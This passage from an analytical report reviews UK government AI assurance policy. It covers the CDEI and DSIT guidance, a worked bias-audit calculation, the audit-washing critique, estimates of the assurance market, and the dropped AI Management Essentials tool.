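After describing the three steps of measuring, evaluating and communicating, the Introduction sets out its six techniques along a spectrum. The spectrum runs from qualitative assessments, for uncertain matters such as a system's effect on society, to quantitative ones, for things that people can measure objectively. Low-risk uses need fewer techniques than high-risk uses.

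Each technique comes with a short example about an unnamed company. An online education platform holds staff workshops to find the risks of personalised videos. A waste company fills in a questionnaire about an AI sorting system. A manufacturer hires a firm to review whether its products meet foreign rules.

The example for formal verification overstates what the method can do. In it, a bank has consultants verify a model that helps assess mortgage applications, which supposedly ensures that "any potential risks or errors are identified" before the model is in use. But if the bank forgot to require equal treatment of older applicants, the verification would not reveal the omission.

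The Introduction then lists five kinds of technical standard. Four come from the roadmap, and the fifth, interface and architecture standards, covers the formats and protocols that let systems work together. The government put the roadmap's point about unstandardised audits more bluntly, writing that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". By that test, the education platform's workshops are advice, because the example mentions no standard.

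The guide ends with five actions for organisations:

1. Check which existing laws apply, such as data protection law and the Equality Act 2010.
2. Train staff in AI assurance.
3. Review internal governance, so that problems quickly reach someone who can deal with them.
4. Watch for new guidance from regulators.
5. Consider helping to write AI standards.

These are sensible first steps, and most are cheap, though none involves commissioning an assessment of an AI system. The roadmap was meant to create a market for assurance and had put demand first among its six priorities, but companies could follow all five pieces of advice without buying anything from that market.

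The Introduction followed an earlier AI assurance guide, which the CDEI had released alongside the roadmap in 2021 for practitioners and others who provide or use assurance. The new guide was for people unfamiliar with the subject. It kept much of the 2021 thinking, including the idea of justified trust, the account of assurance's origin in accountancy and the advice to combine several techniques. It also kept some of the older guide's vocabulary. BABL AI's Portfolio entry, for example, uses "compliance audit", "certification" and "bias audit" as terms from the CDEI's guidance. The Introduction included compliance audit and bias audit among its six techniques, but presented certification mainly as a long-term possibility and a part of conformity assessment.

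The guidance's biggest changes were to add a link to the white paper's principles, which did not exist in 2021, and to drop the distinction the CDEI had drawn that year between compliance assurance and risk assurance. The Introduction lists bias audits and compliance audits side by side. Its reading list leaves out both the roadmap and the 2021 guide.

### When does a bias audit give a verdict?

In the Introduction's example of a bias audit, a company has built an AI tool to sift job applicants. An outside auditor gets access to the data and the system, and finds that the tool favours people who live in a certain area. Where people live may be related to their ethnicity, age or disability, so the tool could be discriminating without using any of those characteristics directly. The auditor recommends changes and helps the developers make them. This help is useful, but an auditor that later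 returns to test the tool will be judging its own work.

The example has no numbers, so suppose 200 women and 200 men apply, and the tool shortlists 60 of the women and 90 of the men.

- Women's selection rate: 60 ÷ 200 = 30%
- Men's selection rate: 90 ÷ 200 = 45%
- Impact ratio: 30% ÷ 45% = 0.67

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most successful group, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal rates. To show what standards contribute, the government attached a question to each of its five kinds of standard except interface standards. The auditor needs answers to all four questions before deciding whether a ratio of 0.67 passes or fails.

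The tool is biased if "bias" means unequal selection rates. But suppose that only 80 of the women and 120 of the men were qualified for the job, and that everyone on the shortlist was qualified. The tool then chose 60 of the 80 qualified women and 90 of the 120 qualified men, which is 75% of each group, so the ratio is now 1. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The second also depends on whether the company's definition of "qualified" is fair.

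BABL AI's *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?* advises choosing the metric early, because the quality of the audit depends on it. New York's rules use selection rates or, for tools that give scores, the share of each group scoring above the median. Sample size also matters. With 400 applicants, a gap of 15 percentage points would arise by chance only about once in 500 audits if the tool selected men and women at the same rate. If the tool had shortlisted 6 of 20 women and 9 of 20 men, the ratio of their selection rates would still be 0.67, but chance could easily explain the difference. A standard would have to specify how many applicants are enough and whether to examine combined groups, such as older women, which are smaller still.

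**What level is acceptable?** Holistic AI flags ratios below four-fifths, a rule of thumb from US employment practice. The tool's ratio is below that, and it would have had to shortlist 72 women instead of 60 to reach four-fifths. It would pass with a threshold of 0.6. The Equality Act sets no numerical threshold. The Introduction lists the same two ISO documents under acceptable performance as under measurement, which suggests that no separate standard set a limit.

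A management standard can require the company to name someone responsible, record the finding and act on it. Without such a requirement, the company could file the report and keep using the tool.

### Audit-washing

Seven months before the Portfolio opened, the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, had warned about audits of this uncertain kind. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) argued that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it gives false assurance and may excuse the harm it was supposed to prevent. A company gets credit for an audit without doing the work, much as "greenwashing" lets a polluter look clean.

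One of its examples is a privacy assessment that Google submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission, which often requires companies that have violated people's privacy to get outside assessments of their privacy programmes. Google's assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company during the same period in cases suggesting that it had broken wiretapping law. Such assessments compare a company with its own goals, while an audit in the stricter sense uses standards set by somebody else.

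In Facebook's 2020 civil rights audit, by contrast, the auditors were independent and their report was harsh, but nothing obliged the company to follow it, and Facebook said it would not make every change they wanted. Even a good audit can therefore become audit-washing if the company takes the credit and ignores the findings.

The German Marshall Fund wanted every audit to make clear who was conducting it, what they were examining, why, and how. The Portfolio's submission form covered the first three reasonably well. It covered the fourth less fully because it had no question about the standard an assessor had used, though some published entries link to relevant standards.

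The CDEI's reply, which DSIT repeated on the guidance page, was that including a case study does not mean the government endorses the technique or the organisation, because the aim is only to show the range of options. This honest disclaimer answers the charge that the government was approving weak audits.

However, the lack of endorsement does not help buyers. Companies had told the CDEI in 2022 that they wanted to know "what does good look like?", and a collection that endorses nothing can only show them what is on sale. The unit was also inconsistent about whether it was endorsing the entries. Before the launch, it had promised case studies of "good practice", and Nuala Polo later called the Portfolio "a best practice resource" in reply to a comment on the unit's blog. Suppliers, meanwhile, could advertise their place on a government website, as Advai did when it announced that its entries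 had been "selected".

A disclaimer also does not settle who checks the assurers. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a study of the algorithmic auditing industry, recommended formal evaluation of auditors, possibly with accreditation, and compulsory disclosure of the main parts of audit findings so that others could review them. The Portfolio requires neither. The Introduction reported that UKAS, the national accreditation body, cannot accredit firms that offer "assurance as a service", because it may also have to review the services of those firms' clients. Many of the consultancies a newcomer might hire would be in that group.

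It is also unclear how much such resources help the companies that have them. RAIUK's *Frameworks and Toolkits* (2025), a review by a British research programme on responsible AI, found little evidence about how organisations use the many AI toolkits available or which ones work. It warned of a side industry of "superficial compliance", in which organisations claim to be responsible without changing much.

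## What did the November 2024 platform take from this work, and what became of it?

The AI Assurance Platform was the first of four actions in DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report on the AI assurance market. The CDEI had described this market in 2021 but had not counted its firms or measured their sales. For the new report, the consultancy Frontier Economics estimated the market's size. DG Cities, another consultancy, surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries and interviewed 30 more at length. A third firm ran focus groups with 35 members of the public.

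DSIT credited the RTA with commissioning the research, but some of it began when the unit was still the CDEI. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of public contracts, records an award of £159,725 to Frontier Economics on 21 November 2023 for work ending in March 2024. The notice describes the assurance programme in general terms, but the supplier and dates fit the market study. DG Cities' *Assuring AI* describes its business study as work for the CDEI. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, so the new science secretary, Peter Kyle, published research that the previous government had commissioned.

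### The first count of the market

Frontier Economics estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, with 12,572 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added (GVA). GVA is the value of what firms produce minus the cost of the goods and services they buy to produce it.

Only 84 of the 524 firms specialised in AI assurance, and they produced £0.36 billion of the total. Another 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified firms, and 33 were companies that used AI and did assurance in-house. According to DSIT, specialists and developers employed 96% of the workforce. The other 215 firms therefore had about 500 workers between them, or two or three each, so assurance was a sideline for many of the 524.

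Developers were the largest group of suppliers, partly because outsiders often could not see inside their models. DSIT considered this a weakness because developers may lack legal or ethical expertise, and because the focus groups did not trust assurance that came only from a company with a profit motive.

DSIT also compared the 84 specialists with 17 in a 2023 government study and concluded that the market had grown significantly. Some of the increase may come from differences in how the two studies searched for firms. The count also depends on definitions. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives "over 524 companies" in its foreword and 161 "UK-based assurance firms" in its introduction, without explaining the difference.

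### What businesses and the public knew

*AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024) reported the survey and interviews. Only 44% of leaders were comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI complied with UK regulations. DSIT presented this as a result for all respondents, but Houghton and King seem to have asked only leaders already using AI. The most common reason for discomfort, given by 52%, was a poor understanding of the UK's approach to regulation.

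Familiarity with assurance techniques varied widely:

| Technique | Leaders familiar with it |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 98% |
| Performance testing | 94% |
| Compliance audit | 94% |
| Bias audit | 62% |
| Conformity assessment | 61% |
| Model cards (short documents on a model's purpose, data and performance) | 37% |
| Red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) | 35% |

The best-known techniques are ordinary business practices. A manager who knows risk assessments from fire safety will recognise the term without knowing how to assess an AI system, so the 98% is weak evidence of knowledge about AI. The techniques that leaders knew least were mostly developed for AI.

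The government's term, "AI assurance", had not caught on either. When leaders were asked which term they preferred for this kind of work, 10% chose it and 30% chose "AI governance". One interviewee from a bank called the government's term "too woolly".

Members of the public mostly wanted to rely on shortcuts such as a familiar brand, a recommendation or a kitemark, and asked for detail only about high-risk uses. But the UK had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance that could supply a kitemark. Frontier Economics found that most buyers wanted assurance in order to protect their reputations, as the CDEI had found three years earlier.

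### How good is the £6.53 billion forecast?

DSIT's headline figure was that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035. The implied growth rate is easy to work out:

- Total growth: £6.53 billion ÷ £1.01 billion = 6.47 times
- Annual growth over the 11 years from 2024: 6.47^(1/11) − 1 = 18.5%

Both figures measure GVA. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* labels the forecast as GVA and the current figure as a contribution to the economy, which DSIT's report confirms is also GVA. ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025) mistakenly calls the £1 billion "revenues". The base year is less certain. DSIT later assigned the £1.01 billion to 2024, but an Imperial College London footnote dates the Frontier Economics study to May 2024, so much of its data probably came from 2023 or earlier. Counting from 2023 lowers the growth rate to 16.8%,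 which makes little difference.

Frontier Economics' forecast of £6.53 billion assumed that the market would keep growing at about the rate of the previous five years, "even if many of the current market barriers persist". The figure is therefore roughly what to expect if the government does little, and only growth beyond it could be credited to the platform. DSIT's press release, *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade* (2024), gave the opposite impression. techUK (2024) likewise told its members that the market could reach this size "if market barriers are addressed".

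Young markets often grow quickly from a small base and then slow down, so eleven more years at this pace is a generous assumption. The use of AI has grown much faster, though. Perspective Economics' *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the GVA of the whole UK AI sector at £5.8 billion in 2023 and £11.8 billion in 2024. If spending on assurance grows as fast as spending on AI, 18.5% could be too low. But companies can buy more AI without paying anyone to check it, and the low demand that both the CDEI and Frontier Economics found suggests that many do.

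In September 2025 DSIT published a much higher figure, £18.8 billion by 2035, which would need growth of about 30% a year from the same starting point. The figure depends on removing barriers to widespread AI adoption, a much bigger task than fixing the assurance market. DSIT's roadmap does not show the calculation. In its foreword the AI minister, Feryal Clark, wrote that the market could reach "over £18.8 billion", which makes the figure a minimum, but Clark gave it as a maximum, "as much as £18.8 billion", in a statement to Parliament that day, *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025). The figure is best read as an optimistic scenario, and it exceeds the output of the UK's entire AI sector in 2024.

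### From six priorities to four actions

The four actions cover some of the CDEI's 2021 priorities much better than others.

| Priority in 2021 | DSIT's plan in November 2024 |
|---|---|
| Demand | Action 1: the AI Assurance Platform, with new tools for smaller firms |
| Market | Action 2: a roadmap for third-party assurance |
| Standards | No new action, but continued support for the AI Standards Hub |
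| Professionalisation | One of the options for the third-party roadmap to explore |
| Regulation | No action on assurance; separate plans for binding rules on developers of the most powerful AI |
| Independent research | Action 3: joint work with the AI Safety Institute and more money for its safety grants |

Action 4, a terminology tool, was meant to help companies compare the terms that different countries and industries use. None of the 2021 priorities closely matches it, although the CDEI had wanted standards to define terms.

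The platform's main omission was regulation. In 2021 the CDEI had asked regulators to turn their concerns into requirements that others could check. In 2024 DSIT attributed low demand mainly to a lack of knowledge, which a website could help to correct. Its own research supports this only in part. Many leaders did not understand the rules, but Frontier Economics also found uncertainty about how the UK would apply its rules in future, which a website could not resolve because ministers had not yet decided.

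Frontier Economics recommended giving companies incentives to use assurance, as well as raising awareness of it. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, told Tech Monitor that the market would need legislation too. Birtwhistle welcomed the one strong incentive DSIT was considering, which was to build a new self-assessment tool into the government's purchasing rules.

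### Old guidance and new tools

DSIT described the platform as a "one-stop-shop" for tools, services, frameworks and good practice. Start-ups and small firms in particular struggled to work out which standards and rules applied to them. DSIT named two existing resources for the platform, the Introduction and the Portfolio, both already free on GOV.UK. In the press release, DSIT also promised clear steps for doing impact assessments and checking data for bias, subjects that the older guidance had covered.

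The main new content was to be a set of tools called AI Essentials, modelled on Cyber Essentials, the government's scheme for basic cyber security. The first tool, AI Management Essentials, was a self-assessment questionnaire for companies. DSIT drew its questions from ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and a risk framework from the US standards institute NIST. In doing so, it followed the CDEI's 2021 advice to begin with management standards.

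The AI Management Essentials questionnaire examined how a company managed AI but did not test the AI itself. A recruitment firm could have a policy, a risk register and a named person in charge, score well, and still use a tool that rejected good candidates. The questionnaire might, however, have helped the firm notice and deal with the problem.

DSIT planned to develop the terminology tool with NIST and the UK's National Physical Laboratory. Houghton and King had found broad support for the idea but no agreement on what form the tool should take. The most popular option, an interactive tool based on regulatory principles, had the support of 26% of respondents. Some leaders worried that companies would treat an official list of techniques as requirements. DSIT did not mention the tool in the third-party roadmap or in its 2026 response on AI Management Essentials.

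### A platform announced but apparently never opened

On the day of the announcement, DSIT wrote in its report that it was "seeking to develop" the platform, but wrote in its press release that the platform "brings together guidance and new practical resources", as if businesses could already use it. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI assurance platform for enterprises* (2024) gave 6 November as the launch date.

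The report's wording is more reliable. Tech Monitor noted that the platform did not yet have a name. Scottish AI's *DSIT launches 'Assuring the Future of AI' report* (2024) listed the RTA's two releases that day as the report and a consultation on AI Management Essentials. Computer Weekly probably mistook an announcement for a launch, which was easy to do given the press release.

There is no sign that DSIT later opened a page under the platform's name. The third-party roadmap does not mention one. In February 2026 a peer asked what the government was doing to support innovation in AI assurance. The government's answer on 3 March, in Parallel Parliament's *New Businesses* (2026), cited a new Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory and did not mention the platform.

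In practice, the nearest thing to a one-stop shop has been the Responsible AI Toolkit, a GOV.UK page of links to guidance and research. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the RTA published it on 24 March 2024, more than seven months before DSIT announced the platform. The firm found the toolkit "quite light on content" and hoped it would grow into an "exhaustive one-stop-shop". The government had updated it by 18 November 2024, according to TransportXtra's *Responsible AI toolkit updated* (2024).

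DSIT's *Responsible AI Toolkit* has since grown from three parts to four. One part, the AI Assurance Toolkit, collects guidance on assurance techniques. The others cover data-driven innovation, algorithmic transparency in the public sector and research into public attitudes. The collection does part of what the platform was meant to do by putting official guidance in one place. But a small firm that does not know which rules apply to its hiring tool still has to read the guidance and work that out for itself.

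### DSIT drops the self-assessment tool

The consultation on AI Management Essentials ran until 29 January 2025 and drew 65 responses. The government's response, which DSIT published as *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool*, reported that the vast majority of respondents thought the tool valuable and its structure sensible. The respondents were few and had volunteered, so their approval does not show that ordinary small firms would have used the tool.

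The main complaint was that every organisation would get the same questions. A shop that subscribes to an AI service, for example, cannot say where the training data came from, because the supplier does not tell the shop. Respondents suggested separate routes through the questionnaire for organisations of different sizes and roles.

An overwhelming majority of respondents agreed that putting the tool into government purchasing rules would encourage companies to manage AI better. Most also thought it could harm competition, since small suppliers would find the form harder to complete. They pointed out that somebody would need to audit the answers, because suppliers would be assessing themselves. Their suggestions for protecting small firms included lighter requirements for small contracts and a gradual introduction.

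On 6 February 2026, a year after the consultation closed, DSIT announced that it would not publish the tool or require it in procurement. It planned simpler guidance for small and medium-sized firms that use AI. DSIT said the tool had tried to serve too many kinds of organisation. That criticism was fair, but respondents had offered a remedy, and most wanted the tool. The break-up of the RTA, a week before the consultation closed, may also have contributed to the decision, though DSIT did not give it as a reason.

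The decision removed the platform's first new resource and the report's strongest incentive to use assurance. DSIT also rejected requests to link the questions to particular laws and standards, because these change too often. Without those links, the guidance would be easier to maintain, but it lacks the help that many leaders in the 2024 survey seemed to need most.

### A profession before a quality mark

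DSIT had promised the third-party roadmap by the end of 2024 and published it on 3 September 2025. It covered the quality of assurance, the skills of those who provide it, their access to information about AI systems, and innovation. On quality, DSIT compared three approaches: certifying or registering individual assurers, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms.

In 2021 the CDEI had preferred to begin by accrediting particular services, but by 2025 DSIT considered the market too young for this and chose to start with individuals. There were still few standards for AI assurance, services were often made to order, and certifying a process too early might imply a consensus that did not exist. Certification could also be expensive and slow, taking six months to a year on average under one international scheme for cyber security products.

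Certifying people avoids some of these problems, because a trained auditor can adapt to a new system without waiting for a new standard. But someone still has to decide what the auditor should know. Research for DSIT with the Alan Turing Institute found no clear route into AI auditing, and firms mostly trained auditors themselves. A professional qualification also does not guarantee a sound audit or make auditors independent of the companies that pay them.

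DSIT therefore planned a consortium to lay the groundwork. In its first year, the consortium would write a voluntary code of ethics, help develop a skills framework, and map the information that assurers need from their customers. A certification or registration scheme could follow, perhaps starting with auditors. On access to information, DSIT promised only to explore ways of putting future guidelines into practice, so a company could still refuse to show an assurer its training data.

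BCS leads the resulting AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported the launch on 9 June 2026, but BCS's head of policy development placed it in the week of the July reshuffle. The government probably announced the consortium in June and BCS began its work in July. techUK wrote in *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* that it had signed on as a delivery partner.

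In the roadmap, the government also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways of finding and dealing with the risks of highly capable AI, about twenty times what DSIT had awarded through its earlier competition for ways to audit AI for bias. Applications for the first round were due to open in spring 2026, but it is unclear whether they did. The government did not mention the fund that March when it answered the peer's question about support for this kind of work.

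### Who is responsible for the guidance now?

The Introduction and the Portfolio remain online, but the government did not assign them to a department in its official list of transfers when it abolished DSIT in July 2026. The business department is the most likely owner.

DSIT's GOV.UK page about the Portfolio, dated 30 January 2025, credits the RTA as "a directorate within DSIT", although the unit had reported its break-up eight days earlier. The page still had that description in August 2026, when neither the unit nor the department existed.
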